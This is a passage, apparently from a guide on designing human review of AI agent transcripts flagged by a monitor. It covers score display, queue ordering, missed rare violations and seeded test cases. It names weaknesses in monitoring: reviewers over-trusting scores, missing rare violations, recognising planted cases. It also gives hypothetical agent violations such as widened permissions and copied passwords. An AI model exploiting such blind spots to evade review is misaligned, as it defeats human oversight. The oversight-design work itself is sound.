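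Not knowing the tier makes it harder for a reviewer to choose a criterion. Suppose reviewer A, whose d′ is 2.12, reads the week's 230 High and 270 Medium cases, and a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If she sees the tiers and uses the best criterion for each, she raises about 143 false alarms and misses 0.6 violations. If she knows only that about 6% of the batch are violations and uses the best single criterion, she raises about 204 false alarms and misses 0.8 violations.

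The operator can recover much of this loss afterwards. If the reviewer rates the strength of the evidence instead of answering yes or no, software can combine her rating with the odds of a violation in that tier. The operator can also measure how much a given rating adds within each tier, to guard against counting the same evidence twice. But that requires many known violations, and the Medium sample contains fewer than two a week.

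Hiding the score makes review slower, because the reviewer has no hint about where to look in a long transcript. She may also overlook something the monitor detected. To find out how often this happens, the operator can ask a second person, who does see the score, to reread the cases she cleared that the monitor had scored High.

### Showing the score after a first verdict

A compromise is to have the reviewer record a provisional verdict, then show her the score and let her revise. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared this with showing AI output from the start. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI system gave its confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle if it reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output immediately, and eight saw it only after giving their own answers.

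When the AI system flagged a finding, reviewers who saw the flag from the start marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for reviewers who decided before seeing it. On the findings that experts dispute least, seeing the output from the start raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the system was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was almost the same either way (91% and 90%), and the system alone would have scored 94%.

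Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so deciding first took no longer. But the radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI system's output. Those 70 were about 5% of the answers where they had disagreed with it. In most cases, then, showing the output afterwards was much like not showing it. These radiologists also called the AI's help useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, although with so few participants that gap could be chance.

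*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested the same choice on mammograms. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a scan. Kunar taught twenty people without medical training to recognise a few cancers, then had them read 1,000 mammograms under each of two arrangements. Each set of 1,000 included 100 with a cancer. The software boxed 60 of those cancers correctly, boxed the wrong place in 20 cases and showed nothing in the other 20. It also put a box on a quarter of the healthy images.

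Participants missed 29% of cancers when the boxes appeared with the image and 21% when they answered first and saw the boxes afterwards. False alarms didn't differ significantly. The benefit came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was on the cancer, answering first was slightly worse (11% missed against 6%), so the benefit of answering first would shrink with more accurate software. The order made no significant difference when there was no box, which is the closest match to a violation scored Low, so delaying the score may do little to stop reviewers missing those violations.

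Even the benefit on misplaced boxes is uncertain. Participants answered only "present" or "absent", so anyone who mistook the boxed area for a cancer got credit for finding the real one, as Kunar acknowledges. Participants spent about 1.3 seconds on the first look and half a second on the second, which doesn't suggest that they searched again. A review queue can avoid this ambiguity by asking the reviewer which lines of the transcript contain the violation.

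In a separate experiment, Kunar let participants choose whether to see the marks after their first answer. Participants asked for the marks on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Reviewers given an optional score could likewise leave it hidden most of the time.

A first verdict is useful only if the reviewer takes it seriously. Kunar describes eye-tracking research in which people searched less of an image when they knew that software would mark it afterwards. An operator should suspect that reviewers are waiting for the score if first verdicts get faster or nearly all of them become "harmless".

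### When people dislike the design that helps

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people before they can simply accept advice. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, click to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

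When the system suggested the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They named the right ingredient 8% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and 27% of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 49% for people without AI help. The forcing designs therefore prevented a little less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong advice.

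Across all the questions, however, the two approaches had nearly the same accuracy, at 56% and 57%. These averages imply that the forcing designs also lowered accuracy by about five points when the advice was right. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports making people think first, but it doesn't show that having them decide first works better than the other two designs.

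Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. The veterinary radiologists who decided first also rated the AI system lower for speed, though they worked just as fast as the others. An operator who chose between displays by asking reviewers which they preferred could end up with the one that lets through more mistakes.

Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding thought, which matters because reviewers have to read hundreds of mostly harmless transcripts.

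A score can also discourage people from admitting doubt, and a reviewer who no longer feels unsure has little reason to escalate. In one experiment with 853 participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), automatically displayed advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 35% to 1%. When money depended on the answers, the share fell from 39% to 7%.

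Having reviewers decide before they see the score may not solve this. When radiologists in Fogliato's study saw a finding that the AI system hadn't flagged, those who had decided first wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the output immediately. A safer design would have software forward a case whenever the reviewer's first verdict and the monitor's score strongly disagree. In the earlier example, reviewers would clear 146 cases a week that the monitor scored High. Only 20 escalations a week are available, so a second reviewer should check these cases before any are escalated.

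### Showing a number, a tier or a probability

A reviewer learns little from a raw score of 6 unless she knows how often a 6 turns out to be a violation. A tier is easier to act on because the operator can attach instructions to it, but if the cutoff falls between 7 and 8, it hides the difference between a 5 and a 7 and exaggerates the difference between a 7 and an 8.

The red triangles in the veterinary study show how strong this boundary effect can be. Radiologists who saw the AI output from the start marked 20% of findings as present when the system's confidence was 55% to 59%, but 48% when it was 60% to 65%. Among those who decided before seeing the output, the shares were 25% and 40%. The evidence in the two ranges was probably similar, and the first group could see the exact percentages. An operator who shows tiers should therefore place the boundaries where cases need different handling.

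Graded alarms have advantages over yes-or-no alarms. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested "likelihood alarm displays", which used colours or spoken phrases to show how probable a signal was. Participants did a tracking task while watching a row of numbers for the signal. The graded alarms helped them divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

In 2014, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded alarms with yes-or-no alarms. People trusted the graded alarms more, complied with them more and did better at both the alarm task and a second task. When participants could check the underlying data, they made better decisions about alarms with both systems. Their performance on the second task suffered only with the yes-or-no alarms, presumably because the graded ones helped them decide which alarms to check. In a review queue, the operator has usually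 decided which cases to check before the reviewer opens one, so the reviewer may gain less from seeing the grade.

Hospital software displays an alert when a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* recounts a study by Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) that compared two hospitals whose software used the same source of drug interactions. One hospital sorted its alerts into tiers by severity, and the other showed them all the same way. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other.

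The software at the hospital with tiers blocked the orders behind the 100% figure, and doctors could not override it, so that figure is weak evidence that the labels influenced them. The middle tier is a better test. Doctors at the hospital with tiers accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at the hospital without tiers, so tiering didn't make them neglect this level. Alerts in the lowest tier appeared only as information and required no response, so the acceptance rates can't show whether anyone read them. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

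A severe label without a block can have little effect. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. Most of the overrides were probably reasonable, since pharmacists who reviewed them made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. Compliance rates alone therefore can't show whether doctors are ignoring good warnings or rejecting bad ones. A single combination of blood-thinning drugs caused almost half of the alerts, and the hospital could probably have done more by correcting the rule behind those alerts than by making the label more alarming.

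The third option is a calibrated probability. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 13% of the cases it marks "13%" are violations. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing security analysts such a probability together with a threshold for escalation:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

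If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Knowing this may help a reviewer who assumes she needs to be at least 50% sure. But Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea only in a simulation that assumed analysts would follow the displayed recommendation. The simulation shows that the threshold matters, but it didn't test whether people would use it well.

The number could also mislead in a review queue. A reviewer might escalate every High case because 13% is above the 9% threshold, although she should apply the threshold to her estimate of the probability after reading the transcript. The displayed number also goes out of date when the base rate changes. When violations became ten times rarer in the earlier example, precision in the High tier fell to 1.5%, so still displaying 13% would overstate the risk almost ninefold.

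### Showing reasons or evidence

A score alone gives the reviewer nothing to check, so adding the monitor's reasons seems an obvious improvement. The clearest test is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), which asked online raters to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a rating with a confidence level. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and a tenth worked without help.

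The analysis focused on 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure. The assistant's ratings were right on 60.5% of them, and unaided raters averaged 69.3%. The only display that significantly improved on unaided rating showed raters just the search results and selected quotations, and they reached 73.3%. These raters did better than unaided raters when the assistant's hidden rating was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

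Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and ratings rated 84% to 86% of sentences correctly when the assistant was right. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Showing the rating and confidence without reasoning also led to over-reliance. Neither search results without selected quotations nor two opposing arguments made a clear difference.

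This suggests that a review queue should show the reviewer the relevant parts of the transcript before any opinion about them. In the backup example, the screen could list the command that widened access, the user's messages about the folder and the result of the repair. The list should include anything that might show the action was authorised, since a list of only suspicious commands would amount to a verdict. The reviewer also needs the full transcript, in case the monitor missed something.

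Jain and colleagues found that the best display can change as people gain experience. In a later round, raters from the same pool had become more accurate without help (82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%). Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the display with reasoning, ratings and confidence made raters significantly less accurate than no help. An operator should therefore compare displays again once reviewers know the job. The raters judged about 14 sentences an hour, so the results may not carry over fully to transcripts that take half an hour to read.

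Other studies also suggest that explanations help little when people can't easily check them. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which a total of 92 radiologists each assessed 15 mammogram cases with AI suggestions, about a quarter of which were wrong. Some radiologists could also see a heatmap of suspicious areas, either alone or with a list of the features behind the suggestion. These additions did little to reduce the influence of wrong suggestions.

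The second experiment tested warnings. Before they started, radiologists watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, its strengths, or both, or watched no video. The videos had little effect either. Reminding reviewers that the monitor makes mistakes may therefore not change their verdicts much, even though it might be enough to satisfy the EU AI Act.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) draws a similar distinction between explanations that win approval and explanations that a reader can test. It cites research on language models in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People judged the answers more accurately when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. A reviewer can check a claim like "the user never asked for wider permissions" by searching the transcript, but "this looks like an attempt to gain access" gives her little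 to test.

### Making disagreement as easy as agreement

The study of 2,784 annotators mentioned earlier shows how the work that follows a verdict can influence the verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed each participant ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and participants marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

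They randomly varied three conditions:

- Some participants who marked a figure incorrect also had to enter the correct one.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Some participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. When participants had to enter a correction, they marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. In signal detection terms, the extra work raised their criterion for saying "incorrect". The abstract of the Harvard Data Science Review version of *Bias in the Loop* mentions that people accepted more wrong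 figures but not that they rejected fewer correct ones.

A higher criterion is more dangerous in a review queue, where a miss may be far worse than a false alarm. Suppose reviewer A has to complete a long form whenever she reports a violation. If this raises her criterion in the Medium tier from 0.24 to 0.54, her catch rate there falls from 79% to 70%. If she instead has to justify closing a High case, her criterion may fall and she may report more harmless cases. The operator can avoid both effects by asking for the same short note with every verdict. Beck and colleagues also suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the errors, which in a review queue would mean having someone else write the incident report.

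The accuracy of the first three figures had no clear effect on later answers. This is mildly reassuring for an operator whose monitor performs badly at first, but ten tables are too few to show how months of false alarms would affect reviewers. The bonus had no clear effect either, perhaps because it was small or because the task's difficulty limited how well people could do.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Of the 2,784 participants, 1,230 had completed a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Among these, people who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Suspicion was unusually useful because four of the seven figures were wrong. A sceptical reviewer would gain much less from doubting Low scores that are right 99.99% of the time. Attitudes also weren't assigned at random, so something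 else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy. The researchers recommend a varied group of annotators, which seems better than hiring only sceptics.

Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. They spent about as long on tables they got wrong as on those they got right. A reviewer might similarly confirm that a command ran but not realise that company policy forbids it, and no one could tell from her reading time that she had made a mistake. Showing the relevant rule beside the case might help more than showing the score there.

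### Sorting or shuffling the cases

None of these experiments compared a queue sorted by severity with a shuffled one, so the case for either rests mostly on arithmetic. Sorting protects the most valuable reviews when time runs out. If staff finish only 400 of the week's 500 reviews, the 100 unreviewed cases in a sorted queue are all Medium and contain about 0.6 violations, compared with about six in a shuffled queue, where the unreviewed cases are a random fifth of the total.

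A queue sorted by score reveals the score even if the screen hides it, because the reviewer soon learns that the worst cases come first. Sorting also makes violations much rarer later in the queue: 13% of the first 230 cases are violations, compared with 0.6% of the remaining 270. By the end she has good reason to expect no violations, and her verdicts on Medium cases may reflect their position in the queue as well as their content. In a shuffled queue, the violation rate stays at about 6% throughout.

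Operators can get most of the benefits of both score-based selection and blind review. Software can use the scores to choose the cases, then shuffle them before reviewers see them. If the team falls behind, the software can remove unread Medium cases without revealing which ones they were. Cases where quick action could still prevent harm shouldn't wait in a shuffled queue and can go to a separate on-call reviewer instead. That reviewer will know the cases are urgent, so their verdicts will be less useful as an independent check.

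An operator may want different displays for different cases, because the display that allows the fastest review is poor at producing verdicts independent of the score. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each purpose, though nobody has yet tested these combinations on agent transcripts.

| Purpose | When to show the score | What else to show | Order of cases | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
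| Speed | From the start, as a tier with instructions | The relevant parts of the transcript, with a link to the rest | Most severe first | Reviewers accept wrong scores about as often as right ones |
| Independent check on the monitor | After the reviewer has saved a first verdict, or never | The full transcript and the rules, without highlights until the first verdict | Shuffled | First verdicts become very quick or nearly all the same |
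| Training data for the monitor | Never | The full transcript and the rules, with a scale for the strength of the evidence | Shuffled, with some cases from every tier | Verdicts on the same transcript change when a reviewer learns its score |

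## Keeping reviewers able to catch rare violations

Shuffling the cases hides their scores, but violations remain rare. About 94% of the cases in the shuffled queue of 500 are harmless, and rarity alone can make people miss things. In the 2005 tool search by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did.

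Professionals show this low-prevalence effect too, though not in every study. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) describes research in a working breast-screening clinic, where experts missed many more tumours when tumours were rare. But *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) cites a radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

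### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed the leading explanation in 2010. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one (a change in the criterion), and they also stop searching sooner and conclude that nothing is there (a change in the quitting threshold).

A reviewer could miss a command that widened permissions in a transcript either by quitting before reaching it or by reading it and deciding it is probably fine, because their criterion is too high. Both kinds of miss occurred when Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked people's eyes as they searched for rare letters. Participants never looked at 18% of the targets and looked at another 14% without recognising them, so they missed 32% in total.

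Fleck and Mitroff proposed a simpler cause: people see the target but have already pressed the "nothing here" key out of habit. They repeated the tool search with 20 people and let half of them correct their previous answer. When tools appeared in 50%, 10% and 2% of displays, people who couldn't correct themselves missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools, while those who could missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Before their corrections, the second group had missed about as many as the first.

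Slips of this kind don't explain the whole effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later work in which the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their answers. Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that slips cause many misses in radiology, because their participants answered in under three seconds on average, whereas radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Slips should matter even less when a reviewer reads a transcript for half an hour, although a reviewer who closes dozens of cases in a row could still make them. An "undo" button would be a simple precaution.

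Quitting too soon seems a more serious risk with transcripts than with images, because there is more to skip. In the programming experiment described earlier, participants spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they caught the silent defect. But forcing people to slow down has helped little in image searches, so a minimum reading time may make reviewers wait without helping them catch more violations.

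### What feedback does to the criterion

The best summary of the evidence is a July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition where targets were rare (1% to 30% of trials) and one where they appeared in about half the trials.

Hedges' g expresses a difference in units of the spread between people. By this measure, the criterion, or reluctance to say "target", was 1.80 higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). If criteria follow a normal distribution, the average person searching for rare targets is more reluctant to say "target" than about 96% of people searching for common ones. Discrimination, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, barely changed (a difference of 0.13, with a confidence interval that included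 zero). Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably.

Telling people after every trial whether they were right increased the shift by 0.97, with a wide interval of 0.08 to 1.86. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that an empty display was empty, so people learn how rare targets are and become more reluctant to report one. Summaries after each block of trials had no clear effect, but all six estimates of that effect came from one publication.

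The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying effects. Most of the experiments used prevalences between 2% and 5%, so there is little evidence about rates as low as the Medium tier's 0.6%.

Reviewers of AI agents rarely find out whether they were right, so the effect may be weaker for them than in experiments with constant feedback. Operators who add feedback should choose carefully which cases it covers, because a daily message confirming that yesterday's 80 "harmless" verdicts were correct would mostly teach the reviewer to expect no violations.

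### One reviewer, several base rates

Severity tiers give the same person a different base rate depending on which cases she reads. If reviewer A, whose d′ is 2.12, sets the criterion that produces the fewest errors, her results in the mixed queue of 500 fall between those given earlier for High and Medium:

| What she reads | Share that are violations | Criterion | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
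| High cases only | 13% | 0.89 | 57% |
| The mixed queue | 6.3% | 1.27 | 42% |
| Medium cases only | 0.6% | 2.41 | 9% |

Mixing the tiers helps the reviewer catch violations in the Medium tier, but it lowers her catch rate in the High tier, where nearly all the violations are. An operator who mixes them therefore also needs to tell her how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Some kinds of violation can also be rare even when reviewers see enough violations overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may have been harder to recognise for other reasons. Still, if the High tier's 30 weekly violations are mostly careless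 deletions, a reviewer could become good at spotting deletions and miss the one agent that copies out a password.

### Mammograms with more cancers, with and without AI

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) bears on the effects of both the base rate and the display of a score. The study used 758 mammograms from ordinary screening in Stockholm, half from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, who didn't know this proportion, read the mammograms following Swedish practice, with two readers for each and a discussion of any that either had flagged. Six weeks later, they read them again with an AI system's scores and marks. The researchers compared both sets of decisions with those from the original screening, when cancer was rare.

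The d′ and c values below follow from the published counts. The figures for the AI system alone are the shares it flagged.

| Reading | Cancers recalled | Healthy women recalled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Study, half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.21 |
| Study, half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| AI system alone | 69% | 4% | 2.2 | 0.63 |

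With so many cancers in the list, the radiologists recalled far more women, both with and without cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unknowingly lowered their threshold for recall. This explanation fits the change in c, but d′ also fell sharply, which a change of threshold can't explain. The original radiologists were different people and also knew about symptoms and past biopsies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of prevalence.

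The comparison with and without AI is better controlled because the same radiologists read the same images. The AI system's threshold was set to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so it flagged few cases. When the radiologists could see its output, their criterion moved about halfway towards the system's. They recalled 71 fewer healthy women, but also 23 fewer women with cancer. Their reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds per examination.

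Nearly all the changes were from "suspicious" to "clear". Readers in one position made 66 of these changes and readers in the other made 102, and about a third of the women affected had cancer. Only six changes went the other way. Some of the changes might have happened on any second reading. Changes were most common where the signs of cancer were subtle.

The results suggest that when a queue is sorted by score, the share of violations in the reviewer's list and the monitor's own threshold both shift her criterion. Both may encourage her to report more in the High tier and to close cases in the Low tier. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect a low-risk list to affect radiologists in the same way as the Low tier, but they didn't test one. Their list also had far more cancers than even the High tier has violations, so the effect in a real queue could be much smaller.

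### When rare violations change what counts as one

Rarity can also make people report too much. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues asked people to judge whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, people started calling dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. The researchers called this effect prevalence-induced concept change, and also found it when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. It occurred even when they had warned people about it and paid them to stay consistent.

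When targets are rare, concept change lowers people's criterion for reporting one, whereas the low-prevalence effect raises it. Feedback seems to play a large part in which effect occurs. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had participants search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present on either 80% or 20% of trials. The 106 participants who got feedback after each trial missed more targets when they were rare and stopped searching sooner. The 98 who got no feedback didn't miss more when targets were rare, but they raised more false alarms. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets and compensate.

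This result is weaker in other search tasks. In the studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells that Caruso and colleagues review, removing feedback eliminated the low-prevalence effect but did not reliably cause the opposite shift. Concept change appears most consistently when people classify single items without feedback, and the items vary by degree with no clear boundary between categories.

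Reviewing a transcript involves both searching and classifying, so the same reviewer could make both kinds of error. She might overlook a password that an agent copied into a file because she has stopped expecting one. She might also start reporting trivial permission changes because, with no serious ones left, they are the worst she sees. This second error is easier to make when the criterion is a broad term like "unauthorised" than when it is a specific act like "deleted a production database".

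Concept change could also hide an improvement in the agents. Suppose the High tier contains 30 violations and 200 harmless cases each week, and a reviewer reports 80% of the violations and 2% of the harmless cases. She reports 28 cases, 24 of them violations. If a better-behaved model then cuts the violations to three, but her idea of a violation widens until she reports 10% of the harmless cases, she reports about 22. The operator would see reports fall by about 20% when violations had fallen by 90%.

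Since warnings and payment didn't prevent the drift in Levari's experiments, a written reminder to stay consistent probably won't either. Reviewers could instead compare each borderline case with a fixed set of past cases, some just over the line and some just under it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for agent transcripts.

### Showing people more targets

If rarity causes the misses, making targets less rare should reduce them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) summarises seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce these misses, including slowing responses and pairing searchers. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of trials where targets were common and people got feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

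Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which participants searched 1,000 images of baggage at 2% prevalence without feedback, interspersed with ten bursts of 40 images at 50% prevalence with feedback. Participants missed the rare targets no more often than those in the bursts. Later studies of cytologists and airport screeners found that bursts made them better at distinguishing targets from non-targets, as well as more willing to report a target. However, the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

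Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which had a target. They also did 50 "probe" trials that looked the same but were followed by feedback. Some students did the probes in one burst, with targets in half of them, while the others did them throughout the task, with a target in every one. Both arrangements helped students find the targets in ordinary trials by about the same amount.

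Later experiments showed that the benefit was narrow. When people searched for either a T or an O and every probe contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. In the eye-tracking experiment, people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared in most of the probes, which may explain this. Probes raised the overall catch rate from 68% to 76%, mainly because participants looked at more of the targets.

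In the fourth experiment, probes raised the catch rate whether or not people learned the answers, which suggests that probes work mostly by making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback on missed probes, because a person who never notices the targets can't learn that they are common.

Chen and Howe had tried a similar idea ten years earlier with less success. Australian breast screening uses two readers for each mammogram. Chen and Howe tested whether one reader could do as well if the time saved was used for "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target. These raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. The researchers told participants about the extra images because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists, and they gave feedback only on those images.

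Catch trials probably raised the catch rate when the target was a letter, and there was weak evidence that they also improved discrimination. When the targets were blurry discs that resembled tumours, people found more of them with catch trials, but their false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%. Their discrimination was no better than with two readers, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

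The two papers may conflict less than they seem to. Becker's letters were so distinct that people rarely raised false alarms. If the false alarm rate starts at 1%, a small drop in the criterion could explain the whole rise in the catch rate from 68% to 76% while raising false alarms to only about 1.8%, an increase that would be easy to miss. With blurrier targets, the same kind of shift produces an obvious increase in false alarms. Violations in agent transcripts are often more like the blurry discs, so an operator who adds known violations to a queue should expect more false alarms as well as more catches.

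Using two searchers is a disputed remedy for the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the effect and another in which it didn't. Chen and Howe explain the second result by noting that both searchers tended to miss the same targets. A second reviewer of cleared High cases could likewise miss the same violations as the first.

### Motivation, rewards and false feedback

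Some researchers have tried to change how much people care about the targets. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, ran five experiments with 20 untrained people in each condition. In four of the experiments, participants searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which had a cancer added.

| What the researchers did | Misses | False alarms |
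|---|---|---|
| Told people, falsely, that they missed about 40% of cancers when most people miss 20% | Fewer | More |
| Told people, falsely, that they made too many errors of both kinds | No clear change | More |
| Had people sign a pledge to do their best, then search for letters | Fewer | No clear change |
| Had people sign the same pledge, then search mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
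| Stressed that the work could help save lives | Fewer | No clear change |

The false feedback about misses had the largest effect, but it changed the criterion and left discrimination about the same. False feedback would also be a poor policy for a monitoring team, because reviewers who discovered it would have little reason to believe later reports on their performance. Telling people they were doing better than average made them feel more motivated but didn't reduce their misses.

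The message about saving lives is easier to copy. An operator could show reviewers what happened after a real violation went unnoticed, and explain which mistakes matter most. In Kunar and colleagues' experiment, people who read the message about saving lives took longer to decide that a mammogram was clear. But they were students on a single visit, and the effect may fade after months of reviewing harmless transcripts.

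Rewarding people for finding rare targets has produced mixed results. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had people look for three kinds of target under time pressure and gave more points for the rarer ones. People found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same points, although prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that contradict the idea that rewards restore the detection of rare targets. Rewards would be awkward to use in a review queue, because the operator usually knows the right answer only for planted cases. A bonus for finding those could teach reviewers to look for planted cases instead of violations.

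### Planting known cases in the queue

Airports already test screeners with fake threats during real work. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the image was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard get more training. According to Becker and colleagues, screeners at airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those at airports that hadn't, and found the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, and because the performance data are classified, outsiders can't check how much of the gain came from the test images.

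The equivalent in a review queue is the seeded case, a transcript with a known answer that the operator places among the real ones. Seeded cases can also measure reviewers' performance, but the operator needs many more of them to make violations seem less rare.

**Rate.** Suppose seeded violations replace some of the Medium cases in the mixed queue of 500. About 19 would raise the share of violations from 6.3% to 10%, and about 94 would raise it to 25%, the level that Becker's first experiment reached with scattered probes. Suppose also that reviewer A starts with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If 94 seeded cases lowered her criterion by as much as the eye-tracking result implies, those rates would rise to about 86% and 15%. She would find about 1.3 more real violations a week, even after allowing for the Medium cases she no longer reads.

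That is a small gain for nearly a fifth of the review budget. A clear instruction about how serious a miss would be might lower her criterion just as much without using any reviews. Heavy seeding therefore makes most sense where instructions have failed, or for a short period after a long run of harmless cases. The estimate also assumes that a gain measured in a letter-search task carries over to transcripts, which is doubtful. The probe, catch-trial and motivation experiments all used images that people judged in seconds. Nobody knows whether reading a violation on Monday still makes violations seem common on Wednesday, after 20 long transcripts without one.

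Because probes helped only with the kind of target they contained, the seeded cases should cover every kind of violation the operator worries about, including kinds that have never occurred. If most of the cases involve deleted files, reviewers will learn to look for deleted files. Editing real transcripts is probably better than inventing whole ones, because edited transcripts keep the untidiness of real work. Each edit has to be consistent with what follows. If an agent deletes a table at step 40, a query to that table at step 60 should fail. The operator should also run the monitor on each finished case so that reviewers see it with a believable score.

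Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeded cases, but not which ones they are or when to expect them. Secrecy would be hard to maintain and would damage trust once it failed. But with 94 seeded violations and about 31 real ones, about three in four violations that a reviewer finds are fake, and if she knows about the tests, she may start to assume that a real violation is probably one of them. Software can limit this by identifying each seeded case as soon as she saves her verdict, so that she knows any case it doesn't identify is real. This also keeps seeded cases from using up any of the 20 escalations.

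Immediate feedback also makes it easier for reviewers to learn to recognise seeded cases, because every reveal shows them an example. A reviewer might notice that the invented users never make typing errors, or that the same company name recurs. If every seeded case is a violation, she could catch nearly all of them just by recognising them as seeded, and her results would look excellent even if she got no better at finding real violations. Adding harmless seeded cases, edited in the same way, removes the link between looking artificial and being a violation. The operator can also ask a few reviewers to guess which cases in an old batch were seeded. If they do much better than chance, the library needs new cases.

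## Setting the volume and length of review sessions

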